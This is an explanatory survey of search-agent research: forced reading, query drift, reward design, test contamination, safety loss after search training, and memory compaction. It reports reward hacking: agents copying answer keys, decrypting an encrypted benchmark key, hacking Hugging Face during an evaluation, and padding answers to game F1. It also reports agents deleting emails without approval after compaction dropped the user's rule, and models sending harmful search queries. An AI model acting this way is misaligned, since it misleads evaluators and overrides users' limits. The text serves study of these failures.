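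An answer can have both labels, for example if the agent read one gold passage but nothing about the other names in the question. Finding those names automatically is error-prone, so Roh and Han did it in two ways, with a simple text pattern and with spaCy, a language-processing program. The table shows the distribution of labels across all 3,807 wrong answers.

| Label | Text pattern | spaCy |
|---|---|---|
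| Discipline failure only | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Post-gold-read failure only | 21.4% | 19.5% |
| Both | 11.2% | 13.1% |
| Neither | 20.9% | 17.2% |

The two labels mostly apply to different wrong answers. Their measured overlap is 11.2% to 13.1%, far below the 60% at which Roh and Han would treat them as one label. An agent builder who only improves the model's reasoning would therefore leave many of the errors in place, because in those cases the model never saw the passages it needed.

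The overlap is low partly because of how the labels are defined. An agent that read nothing cannot have read a gold passage, so the most common discipline failure rules out the post-gold-read label. MuSiQue lowers the overlap further because the version in the study lacks complete gold-passage markings, so the post-gold-read label never applies there. Going by the accuracy scores, MuSiQue supplied 2,085 of the 3,807 wrong answers. On the other two sets alone, the overlap is 25% to 29%. That is still well below 60%, but the balance between the two problems changes, since about 72% of the wrong answers on those sets came after the agent had read at least one gold passage.

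### Forcing the agent to read

READ-GATE is a rule in the software around the model. If the agent submits an answer before it has read anything, the software rejects the answer and prompts the agent to read a promising passage first. After one read, the agent can answer at any time. The model, the search engine and the amount of reasoning stay the same, so the rule also tests whether the missing read caused the error.

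Roh and Han compared READ-GATE with two alternatives. The first was a stricter prompt that removed the exception for snippets and forbade the agent to answer before reading. The second automatically inserted the text of the top-ranked passage into the conversation whenever READ-GATE would have intervened. The last three columns give the percentage-point change in accuracy for GPT-5 mini at minimal effort.

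| Question set | Discipline failures | Accuracy with no change | READ-GATE | Stricter prompt | Inserted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 13.3% | 79.6% | +3.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 22.1% | 64.4% | +5.3 | −2.8 | −7.4 |
| MuSiQue | 57.0% | 34.2% | +9.4 | +3.2 | +3.9 |

READ-GATE helped most where discipline failures were most common. On questions where the agent had originally skipped reading, forcing it to read raised accuracy by 14.9 to 19.9 points. The search had usually already found something useful, since 94% of forced reads opened a gold passage on the two sets where these were marked. But most of the MuSiQue answers in this group were still wrong after the agent had read something, so skipped reads were only part of the problem.

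The stricter prompt failed partly because the model didn't follow it. It still skipped reading on 12.4% of HotpotQA questions and 48.1% of MuSiQue questions, whereas READ-GATE cut these rates to 0.3% and 3.8%.

The inserted text arrived as a message from the user, and the model sometimes replied to the message instead of answering the question. One HotpotQA question asks whether Steel Venom or Wicked Twister is farther north. With READ-GATE, the agent read a passage and correctly answered "Wicked Twister". When the same passage arrived as a message, the model thanked the user for the extra context and asked whether it should re-evaluate. Such replies made up 21 of the 53 HotpotQA cases in which the agent answered correctly with READ-GATE but incorrectly with inserted text.

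A follow-up on 500 MuSiQue questions presented the inserted passage as the result of a read action that the agent hadn't taken. This raised accuracy by 5.2 points, compared with 4.4 for the user message and 8.2 for READ-GATE. Roh and Han suggest that a model makes better use of a passage it has asked for, though they don't claim to have isolated the cause. The choice of passage could also explain the difference, because the inserted text always came from the top-ranked result, while agents under READ-GATE chose that result only about half the time and may have picked a better one. The margins of error for the 5.2-point and 8.2-point gains also overlap widely.

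At medium reasoning effort, READ-GATE stopped helping. Accuracy didn't change on HotpotQA, but fell by 7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and by 4 on MuSiQue. Each test used only 100 questions, and only the 7-point loss was statistically significant. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the share of trajectories that reached the ten-turn limit rose from 15% to 35%, and all eight answers that changed from right to wrong came from trajectories that ended at that limit. The rule does little for an agent that already reads reliably, and following it can use up turns.

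Medium effort without READ-GATE was also far more accurate than minimal effort with it, scoring 90.8%, 88.8% and 67.1% over the full 1,000 questions per set. READ-GATE therefore closed only 22% to 29% of the gap between minimal and medium effort. It is mainly useful for a cheap model that often searches and then answers without reading, a pattern that can be found in the model's logs without an answer key.

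### Thinking more and reading less

More reasoning effort reduced discipline failures in GPT-5 mini but increased them in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. Roh and Han ran Gemini on the same 3,000 questions with thinking switched off, and again with a budget of 1,024 thinking tokens before each response. With thinking on, the share of questions answered without reading rose by 5.7 percentage points on HotpotQA, 24.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 42.6 on MuSiQue. Correct answers fell by 44, 67 and 73 per 1,000 questions, respectively.

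One question asked for the genus of a virus that causes fever, chills, muscle pains and sometimes liver damage. With thinking off, the agent searched, read a passage on yellow fever and correctly answered "Flavivirus". With thinking on, it used the full 1,024 tokens, searched once, read nothing and repeated the symptoms without naming a genus.

Skipped reads accounted for roughly half of the answers that changed from right to wrong on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Most of the others involved the same number of reads as before, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA some were cut off mid-sentence because thinking had used up part of the output limit. The result shows that a larger thinking budget doesn't guarantee more reading, but it comes from a single model, so it doesn't establish how often a larger budget leads to less reading.

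Roh and Han limit their claims to English questions of the Wikipedia type and to agents with a separate, visible read action. They tested mostly cheap models and leave larger ones to future work. READ-GATE relies on the search returning useful passages, and a single read may not be enough, since 43% of discipline failures occurred after the agent had read at least one passage. Seven smaller tests with open Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters mostly showed little change. The only statistically significant change was a 6-point gain for the 3B model on MuSiQue.

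### Choosing which document to open

A forced read is most likely to help when the list of results is short and good. Li and Zhao (2026) tested a harder case in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*. The agent had to identify one scientific paper from a description and could request lists of up to 200 candidates. They used 540 questions and a model served as gpt-5.6-luna.

When the agent wrote its own short keyword queries, the correct paper appeared in its search results on 476 questions, but it looked inside that paper on only 191. On 277 questions, just over half of the total, the correct paper appeared in the results, the agent never looked inside it, and the agent's answer was wrong. Low ranking doesn't fully explain this, because even when the paper first appeared among the top five results, the agent never looked inside it on 83 of 175 questions.

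The counts imply that the agent answered correctly on 125 of the 191 questions where it opened the correct paper, and on only 8 of the 285 where it saw the paper listed but didn't open it. Opening the paper can't explain the whole difference, because an agent is more likely to open a paper that already looks right.

Li and Zhao then tried a stricter rule than READ-GATE. After every search, the agent had to look inside a listed paper before it could search again or answer. If it tried to skip this step, the software looked inside the highest-ranked unread paper for it. The agent made 27.4% more look-ups, but accuracy stayed at 24.6% because 60 questions changed from wrong to right and 60 from right to wrong. The 1,720 forced look-ups reached the correct paper on only 22 questions. Li and Zhao ran each condition once, so some of the 120 changes may be due to chance. They also added the full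 text of the correct papers to the collection, which probably made those papers easier to find than in an ordinary library.

The difference from the earlier result makes sense because nearly every forced read on Roh and Han's marked sets opened a useful passage, while almost none did for Li and Zhao, so the rule mostly made their agent read more of the wrong papers. *ITER* (2026) also found a gap between finding and opening documents. In tests of two search engines built for agents, agents opened relevant documents at only about 60% of the rate at which their searches returned them.

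A rule about reading can't help if the search results never include the right page. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave agents a wrong hint and recorded the runs in which they repeated it as their answer. Qwen3.5 repeated the hint in ten runs. Its searches returned the page with the correct answer in eight of those, but it opened the page in only three, so better reading might have helped. Nemotron repeated the hint in 21 runs and needed different queries, because its searches in those runs never returned the correct page.

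### How queries drift

Lin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Fishing for Answers*, define query drift as rewriting that departs from the original query and retrieves less relevant results. This can happen when the user's question is only one sentence in the agent's working memory, surrounded by pages of retrieved text about related subjects.

Suppose a user asks, "How did communal land rights change in Namibia under President Pohamba?" The agent's first search returns a page that also discusses the government's purchase of commercial farms. The agent searches for that subject next, finds a comparison with Zimbabwe, and searches for that too. The table shows how many words each query shares with the one before it and with the user's question.

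| Query | Shared with previous query | Shared with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Pohamba communal land rights Namibia | – | 5 of 5 |
| Pohamba land reform commercial farms Namibia | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| commercial farms land reform Namibia Zimbabwe | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Zimbabwe commercial farms land reform harvests | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Each of the last two queries changes only one word in the previous query, so each step looks reasonable. But by the end, the agent is researching harvests in another country. It could write an accurate, well-sourced answer that doesn't cover communal land in Namibia at all.

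An agent sometimes needs a query that is far from the original question, as the search for Nujoma's successor showed. Such a query is useful if it brings in a fact that the question needs, but it has drifted if it replaces part of the question with something else. Counting the words that the query shares with the question can't distinguish these cases.

### What studies of drift have measured

Surveys treat drift as an established danger. Mishra and colleagues, for example, list "retrieval misalignment" among the severe risks of agentic RAG but don't estimate how often it happens. The studies that measure drift mostly measure distance between queries, without showing that the distance caused wrong answers.

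The largest is by Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*. They analysed 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a search service for researchers, between June and December 2025. They converted each query into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the gap between the first query $q_1$ and the last query $q_n$ in a session:

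$$\text{gap} = 1 - \cos(q_1, q_n)$$

The gap is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction, and it grows as the meanings diverge. It averaged 0.21 in fact-finding sessions, 0.22 in how-to sessions and 0.28 in sessions that needed comparison or analysis. The average gap between two queries picked at random from the logs was about 0.88, so the typical session ended close in meaning to where it started.

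These averages probably understate drift. The logs don mark where sessions begin, so Ning and colleagues grouped queries partly by similarity of meaning. If an agent jumped to a distant subject, their data would show a new session, and the jump wouldn't count as drift. The logs also omit what the user typed. The first query is often already a rewritten version of the question, so any drift in that rewriting can't be measured. The logs don't record whether the agent's answer was right, and Ning and colleagues don't claim that drift does harm.

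In the logs, about 37% of rewritten queries moved to another aspect of the same topic, 32% nearly repeated the previous query, 22% narrowed it and only 9% broadened it. An agent that has followed a side issue usually needs to broaden its search to get back, so drift may persist because agents rarely do so. On average, 54% of the new words in a query appeared in documents that earlier searches had returned. This is consistent with retrieved text steering the next query, though the agent could have chosen the same words without it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that queries used more material from earlier results and became more specific as a search went on.

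*Harness-Search* (2026) suggests that distance from the first query isn't necessarily a defect. Its system, in which several agents coordinate a long search, kept using words unlike those in its initial search, while several competing systems drifted back towards their starting terms. Harness-Search also found more of the relevant documents. The comparison shows that an agent can do worse by staying too close to its first query, though it doesn't prove that the new wording caused the improvement. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) reports both tendencies in the same runs, with agents alternating between large rewrites and exact repeats of earlier queries.

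The evidence is firmer that off-target documents harm an agent's answers once it has retrieved them. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed every document that supported the correct answer from the collection behind BrowseComp-Plus, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. Without search, the models answered an average of 26.1% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When they searched the stripped collection, the average fell to 6.2%. Every model did worse, because searching led them away from answers they could already give. The test is extreme, since a drifting agent normally still has some relevant text in memory. The score also penalizes a model for declining to answer when it finds no support, though a user might prefer that to a lucky guess.

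### Keeping the search tied to the question

The simplest protection is to search with the user's own words as well as the agent's. Lin and colleagues built a system for questions about government documents in which the agent's first search automatically triggers another with the original question, so the agent starts with results from both. They report that their additions to the basic loop were effective, but this one operates only on the first turn, so it can't correct an agent that drifts from the question later.

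Another option is to give the search engine the original question along with every query. The engine can then favour passages that help with the whole task, even if the query has drifted from the question. *Agentic-R* (2026) trained a search engine this way, then removed the question from its input, and performance fell by 0.7 points. Such a small drop gives little reason to think that drift was causing many errors on those tests, whose questions were complete and precise to begin with.

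Real questions are often underspecified. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected 203 cases in which researchers had reworded a question after seeing an agent's answer. In 176 of them, the final version contained information missing from the first, most often a precise technical term or a limit on scope, such as a period or place. The team then removed such details from standard test questions and gave both versions to three research agents: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools.

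With the vaguer questions, the agents' queries drifted further, switched between aspects of the topic more often and used fewer of the user's words. More of the query words came from neither the question nor any retrieved document, which suggests the agents were filling the gaps from their training. The answers covered less of what the original question asked for. Yet for the two agents whose citations Wen and colleagues could check, the cited sources supported the claims about as often as before. The user got a well-sourced answer to a somewhat different question, and checking the citations would not have revealed the problem. Because the missing details changed both the searches and the answers, the experiment can't show how much of the lost coverage came from drift itself.

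Tying the search to the original question can't restore a detail that the user left out, but the agent could ask for it. In these tests, the agents most often showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued without asking. In three of the four kinds of vague question, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no sign of noticing the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have noticed only the more serious gaps, where guessing what the user meant was least likely to work.

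## Search policies that pursue the wrong objective

When a user asks for Nujoma's successor, an agent that stops after finding Nujoma and answers with his name fails the user and earns no reward, so better training should help. An agent can also earn a high score and still fail the user, and more training on the same score then makes it worse. Such an agent "pursues" the score only in the sense that it makes choices that raise the score even where they do nothing for the user, which doesn't require the policy to have a plan.

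The two faults are hard to tell apart until the score stops reflecting how well the agent does the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes self-improving agents whose tests happened to include a case that no agent could pass without cheating. Some runs passed it because the agents had read the answer key. In one, the agent's recorded reasoning mentions "the ground truth expectation" and a plan to "output this exact string". Such runs scored 47 out of 47 (100%) on a set of contract-analysis tasks, compared with 68.1% in a clean sandbox. The sandbox also removed the agents' tools, so the answer key may not explain the whole gap.

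An agent that takes a shortcut to a high reward doesn't always fail the user. *SAGE*, a 2025 paper on query rewriting that shares its name with the literature-search study above, reports agents that earned high rewards by copying the original query. Its designers call this reward hacking because they wanted the agents to explore other wordings. But the copied queries earned those rewards because the search engine already handled them well, so users might have had little to complain about.

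### How rewards leave room for it

The simplest rewards compare the final answer with a reference. Suppose an agent searches once on the Namibia question, finds a list of later presidents without dates, and answers "Hifikepunye Pohamba, Hage Geingob, Nangolo Mbumba". A program that checks whether the answer contains the reference gives this answer full marks, although the user still doesn't know who succeeded Nujoma. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which presents a training method for search agents, reports the same behaviour in early experiments. With an exact-match reward, the model often wrote very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one. A strict match would have given those answers no reward, so the check was probably looser.

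*ZeroSearch* switched to F1, the word-overlap score that SAAS also uses:

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2 \times IN}{PN + RN}$$

$IN$ is the number of words that the answer shares with the reference, and $PN$ and $RN$ are the lengths of the answer and the reference. The list above has six words, two of which match the two-word reference, so it scores 4/8, or 0.5. The correct name alone scores 1. An agent that knows the answer therefore scores higher by giving only that name, but an agent that is unsure can score higher by listing candidates than by guessing. If the three names seem equally likely, choosing one scores 0.33 on average and listing all three scores 0.5. With $n$ equally likely two-word names, the list scores $2/(n+1)$ and a guess averages $1/n$, so the list scores higher whenever there is more than one candidate.

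Other rewards encourage well-formed output, such as a search request that the software can read. In *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the first training stage gave 0.5 for making at least one search, 0.5 for correct formatting, and nothing for the answer. An agent could search for "Namibia", ignore the results, answer "Sam Nujoma" in the right format and score the maximum of 1. This stage used 350 questions and was meant only to teach the model how to call the search engine. The next stage replaced the search reward with an F1 reward for the answer.

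Adding an answer reward doesn't guarantee that the agent uses what it finds. If the model remembers from training that Pohamba succeeded Nujoma, it can make the same pointless search, ignore the results and give the right name, earning full reward for both format and answer. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "tool-call hacking". Its definition suggests testing for the problem by changing the retrieved text in a way that ought to matter and checking whether the reasoning or the answer changes. If neither does, the agent isn't using the search results, and it will repeat whatever it remembers even after the facts have changed.

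As a remedy, Ma and colleagues make the agent state after each search whether the results helped and cite the passages that did. The agent receives +1 if the format is valid, the verdict agrees with the citations and the cited passages exist, and −1 otherwise. This reward is itself a format reward, because citing any passage on the list would satisfy it. They therefore add a reward that depends on how the model's verdict shifts when the cited evidence changes, and another for agreement between the evidence and the final answer.

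Research reports rarely have a single reference answer, so designers often use another language model to judge them. Suppose the agent has found only the passage about Nujoma. Instead of searching again, it writes a polished page on his presidency, with a citation for every sentence and a mention of "a peaceful handover to his successor". A judge that scores depth and citations might rate this page above the bare answer "Hifikepunye Pohamba". *RLAR* (2026) found that models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote outputs 30% longer than those of models trained partly on fixed rules, though the tasks didn't involve search. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that one change to an agent had no real content but won a higher score by matching the judge's phrasing.

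Training on such rewards may make exploits more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning, on tasks with tools. The exploit rate was 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which treats the comparison as suggestive because it covers one family of models and one set of tasks.

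### Finding the answers to the test

Many test questions are on the open web with their answers, and a search agent can find them. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) measured how often three agents from the search company Perplexity did this. They used the standard tests SimpleQA, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 expert-written questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets.

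This happened on about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of GPQA attempts. In one case Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer, compared it with the one in a copy of HLE, and gave the copied answer instead.

Agents scored higher on contaminated HLE questions than on the rest, but those questions might have been easier. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions to check, accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leaks added only about half a point to the overall HLE score, because few questions were contaminated. But that estimate covers only Hugging Face. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA also fell when the agents could use only pages dated before the test's release, which suggests that later pages on other sites were helping, legitimately or not. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never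 retrieved Hugging Face pages, possibly because their search tools couldn't read them.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaked answers beyond Hugging Face. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent, on six medical tests and had a language model check whether each page the agent opened gave the answer to the question. They also compared the agent's provisional answer on the turn it found a leak with its answer one turn later. The table shows four of the tests.

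| Test | Questions with a leaked answer | Correct when found | Correct one turn later |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 507 of 2,089 (24%) | 19% | 79% |
| MMLU (medical) | 42 of 544 (8%) | 18% | 82% |
| MedQA | 34 of 1,273 (3%) | 8% | 90% |
| MedXpertQA | 23 of 2,450 (1%) | 8% | 48% |

The jumps in accuracy overstate how much the agent learned from the leaks. A turn with no provisional answer counted as wrong, so some of the gain came from the agent giving an answer where it had previously given none. Retrieving a page that contained the question's wording but not its answer had no consistent effect, which supports the view that the answer itself made the difference.

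Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated overall scores by up to 4% on a 149-question subset of HLE. That figure matches the gap between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on the 77 where its searches returned no suspicious links (20.8%), though the two groups may differ in difficulty. The agent found explicit answers to only three questions, so those answers can't have added more than two points.

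Frequent leaks can also change the score very little. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial Google agent, opened a page containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without.

OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested while working on BrowseComp, identified the test, and decrypted the answer key. Anthropic later corrected the model's published scores. An improved check found three more "unintended solutions" in the best single-agent run, and counting them as wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The same check flagged eleven in a multi-agent run. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those eleven questions, and the agents still answered eight correctly, which lowered the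 score from 86.81% to 86.57%.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns agents that hacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation, apparently to understand how the scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

### Whether the fault lies in the test

Users ask search agents to find published answers. Someone with a medical question would want the agent to use a page where an expert had already answered it rather than ignore the page and reason from scratch. On this view, the fault lies with the people who set a reasoning test, gave the agent a search engine and left the answers online.

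Much of the evidence fits this objection. Han and colleagues gave their agents the same prompts as models without search, and they argue that tests such as HLE were never designed to measure searching. Wang and colleagues found that Valyu, an agent that seems to rely on curated sources, never opened a leaked answer on 100 MedQA questions but had a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in the PubMed database. An agent that finds the article behind a question has arguably done excellent research. NIST, the US standards institute, warns of a similar problem in tests built from old software bugs, where an agent with internet access can look up the original fix, as a working programmer would.

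The objection is weaker if the agent knew that the source was out of bounds. Perplexity's agents sometimes acknowledged in their reasoning that they had found a dataset containing the question and its answer, but that doesn't show they knew it was forbidden. Han and colleagues leave open whether the models knew they were being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 is a stronger case because the answers were encrypted, which is a clear sign that the test's designers didn't want anyone taking it to read them, though it isn't an instruction from the user. The contract-analysis agents' behaviour is the hardest to explain innocently. In their recorded reasoning, they treated the expected output as the thing to reproduce, and copying it would be useless on any contract that wasn't in the test.

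None of these studies measured whether the behaviour appears outside tests, where ordinary questions have no answer key to find. The closest everyday equivalent is an agent that copies a stated answer without checking that it fits the question. Wang and colleagues saw this happen when some websites listed the multiple-choice options in a different order. The leaked answer misled the agent at first, though the agent often corrected itself within a turn or two. An agent that copied from a wrong page in the same way would give the user a false answer.

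Guessing an answer first and then searching for confirmation may be another common form of this failure. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of science questions, conjectures that answer-match rewards encourage this, because a guess can earn a reward while giving up earns nothing. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, search agents solved many BrowseComp questions in a few steps, apparently by confirming what they remembered. The pattern disappeared on LiveBrowseComp's time-sensitive questions, where the agents searched for much longer. This suggests that agents do research when they have no answer to confirm.

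Most of the leaks show that a score is inflated, which is a fault in the test. Cases where an agent decrypts or copies an answer key are better evidence of a policy that pursues the score, but they are few and all come from evaluations.

### What search training does to refusals

A reward can also damage behaviour it doesn't measure. Models learn to refuse harmful requests before they learn to search. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still refuse after search training. They started with Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a 3B Llama model, all of which had been trained to refuse, and trained them to search on a set of ordinary factual questions. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the right format.

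The team then gave the models harmful requests from a pool of 1,170, on subjects such as cybercrime and social engineering. A separate language model scored how firmly each model refused, how safe its whole response was, and how safe each search query was. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with higher meaning safer, and correlated well with human ratings on a sample of 100 requests.

Without interference, the search-trained models refused about as firmly as the originals, scoring above 90. They often turned a harmful request into a harmless query, for example by looking up the legal consequences of money laundering instead of how to do it. The Llama model was less reliable and produced harmful queries in 57.1% of cases when it searched the web.

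Yang and colleagues then used a short trigger that made the models search before they could refuse. This lowered refusal scores by up to 23.8%, response safety by up to 31.8% and query safety by up to 69.6%. The original models more often searched for something safe and stopped, while the search-trained models kept sending harmful queries until they found an answer. The user supplied the trigger, so this wasn't prompt injection.

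The likely reason is that search training rewards queries that closely match the question, since those tend to find the answer. This keeps an agent on topic when the question is factual, but safety on a harmful request depends on the query moving away from what the user asked. Under the trigger, the average similarity between Qwen's queries and the harmful request rose from 0.62 to 0.86 (the maximum is 1). As training went on, accuracy on ordinary questions rose while query safety under the trigger fell.

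The team also found a direction in the models' internal activity that separates harmful queries from safe ones. Search training moved the models about 2.5 times further towards the harmful end. The proposed repair subtracts a penalty for this from the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda \max(0,\; \hat{h} \cdot \hat{d})$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ is the usual reward, $\hat{h}$ represents the model's internal state as it begins a query, $\hat{d}$ is the harmful direction, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Queries on the safe side are not penalized. Within 200 training steps, the penalty restored query safety to the original models' level, with little loss of accuracy and no harmful examples in the training data. Penalizing a random direction instead had no such effect.

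However, the original Qwen and Llama models were already weak on query safety, scoring only 36.1 and 27.6 in a separate test on 271 harmful requests. Search training made this weakness worse, and the repair undoes only the added damage. Yang and colleagues tested the repair against the same trigger that had exposed the problem, so an attacker who adapts to the penalty might still get past it. They trained each of their 16 combinations of model, algorithm and search engine only once, though the decline appeared in all of them. Commercial agents may also have safety filters that these models lacked.

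Another approach is to include safety in the agent's training objective. *SafeSearch* (2025) trains search agents to be both safe and useful, with rewards for the final output and for the safety of each query. *COMPASS* (2026) points out that queries are the only intermediate actions this method supervises, so training can't easily locate an unsafe step that isn't a search.

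## How an agent's own errors corrupt its memory

A policy that pursues the user's task still makes bad choices if the agent's memory is wrong, which can happen without anyone tampering with it. The agent writes much of this memory itself, so it can introduce an error whenever it states a conclusion, condenses its notes or saves a lesson for later. The damage depends on what the agent does next and whether it can remove the error in time.

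### An invented claim and the search that seems to confirm it

In Mishra and colleagues' formal model, the agent's own conclusions enter working memory without any check on whether they are true. Suppose the agent working on the Namibia question vaguely recalls Hage Geingob from training and writes "First president: Geingob". The note is then stored alongside the retrieved passages, and the agent bases its next query on it.

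A cautious agent might check the note by searching for "Hage Geingob first Namibia". Plenty of pages match those words, because Geingob was the country's first prime minister, and the agent may take them as confirmation. But a result supports a claim only to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were false. Say, for illustration, that the agent starts at even odds, and that such pages turn up 95% of the time if Geingob was the first president and 90% of the time if he wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the claim is true becomes:

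$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.90} \approx 0.51$$

The search has raised the probability only from 50% to 51%, but memory now holds several pages that appear to support the note. Searching for "presidents of Namibia" would have been a real test because the results would have named Nujoma.

The agent can still recover at this point, because the documents haven't changed and one neutral search could correct the note. But it has no particular reason to run that search, and even finding the correction may not be enough. In the wrong-hint experiment described earlier, in most of the runs where Qwen3.5 repeated the false hint, its searches had returned the page with the correct answer. Those runs were all failures, so they don't show how often agents recover.

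### How errors build up over a run

A simple model shows why repair matters more as tasks get longer. At each step, sound memory becomes corrupted with probability $p$, and the agent repairs corrupted memory with probability $r$. If $c(t)$ is the share of runs with corrupted memory after $t$ steps, then:

$$c(t+1) = c(t)(1-r) + (1-c(t))\,p$$

The first term counts corrupted runs that the agent fails to repair, and the second counts sound runs that become corrupted. The share stops changing when the two flows balance, at $p/(p+r)$. Starting from sound memory, the share after $t$ steps is:

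$$c(t) = \frac{p}{p+r}\left[1 - (1-p-r)^t\right]$$

The table uses invented values, with a 5% chance of corruption at each step.

| Steps | Corrupted runs, no repair | Corrupted runs, $r = 0.20$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 15% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 20% |
| 50 | 92% | 20% |

Repair roughly halves the corrupted share at ten steps. By 50 steps, an agent with repair usually has sound memory, while an agent without it almost never does.

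The model assumes that memory is either sound or corrupted, that $p$ and $r$ are the same at every step and in every run, and that a repair removes all the damage. None of these assumptions holds for real errors. For example, agents make more errors on hard questions than on easy ones. If the half of runs on hard questions had a 10% chance of corruption per step and the other half had none, the average would still be 5%, but only 33% of all runs would be corrupted after ten steps without repair.

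Errors also get harder to remove as the agent builds on them. If the chance of repair starts at 20% and halves with each further step that an error stays in memory, about 65% of errors become permanent. The corrupted share of memory reaches 30% after ten steps and keeps rising. With a constant 20% chance of repair, it would reach 19% after ten steps and level off at 20%. Correcting a memory also doesn't undo what the agent did while the memory was wrong, such as sending an email.

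### Instructions lost in compaction

Compaction can make repair impossible by deleting the text the agent would need. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, information that compaction discards does not reach the model in later steps of the session. An agent can often find a lost fact by searching again, but it may have no other copy of a lost user instruction.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, posted on X that she had told OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete her inbox. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment modelled on the incident. The experiment shows that compaction can cause this behaviour, but it can't establish what happened in Yue's session.

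The agent in the experiment ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and could list, read and delete emails. The user asked it to suggest deletions and added, "don't act until I tell you to". Once the session passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarised it, and a scripted message such as "continue" told the agent to carry on. The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of 100 sessions, but deleted emails without approval after it in 30 of them.

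The summary kept the user's rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the sessions where the rule was lost (37%) and in 2 of those where it was kept (8%). In one session, compaction removed the rule and also left a false account of the task in memory. The summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten. False accounts like this may be why repeating the rule in the next message only lowered the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

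The before-and-after comparison isn't exact, because the message telling the agent to continue arrived only after compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by making the same request with and without compaction. Each of its nine tasks sets a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asks for something that breaks it. With the full history in context, none of the seven models broke the rule. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of episodes. Rates ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

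When Chen did not state the rules, the models broke them 47% of the time. Compared with that baseline, compaction removed roughly two-thirds of the rules' effect. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, but by only 6 points for safety rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not destroying a live database. Rules in the system message, which the surrounding software kept intact, lost none of their effect.

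Chen also tested whether the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in a long, uncompressed session. It broke the rule 60% of the time with a summary that omitted it, and 0% of the time after Chen put the rule back. An agent can therefore recover fully if something restores the instruction before it acts, but it can't do this on its own if the summary was its only copy.

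How often an agent broke a company rule depended heavily on which model wrote the summaries it worked from. The table shows the results for each pairing of agent and summary-writing model, with 15 episodes per pairing.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, causes the failure. That slightly overstates the result, since Claude broke far fewer rules than DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. Tightening the summary limit from 300 words to 15 cut the share of summaries that kept the rule from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Chen used tight limits in the main experiment, so agents with longer summaries may do better.

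### What repeated compaction removes

Long tasks need many compactions, and each new summary starts from the last one. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues studied this in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), using frontier models that had to rebuild existing programs from scratch. The task had three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The prompt for each summary included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

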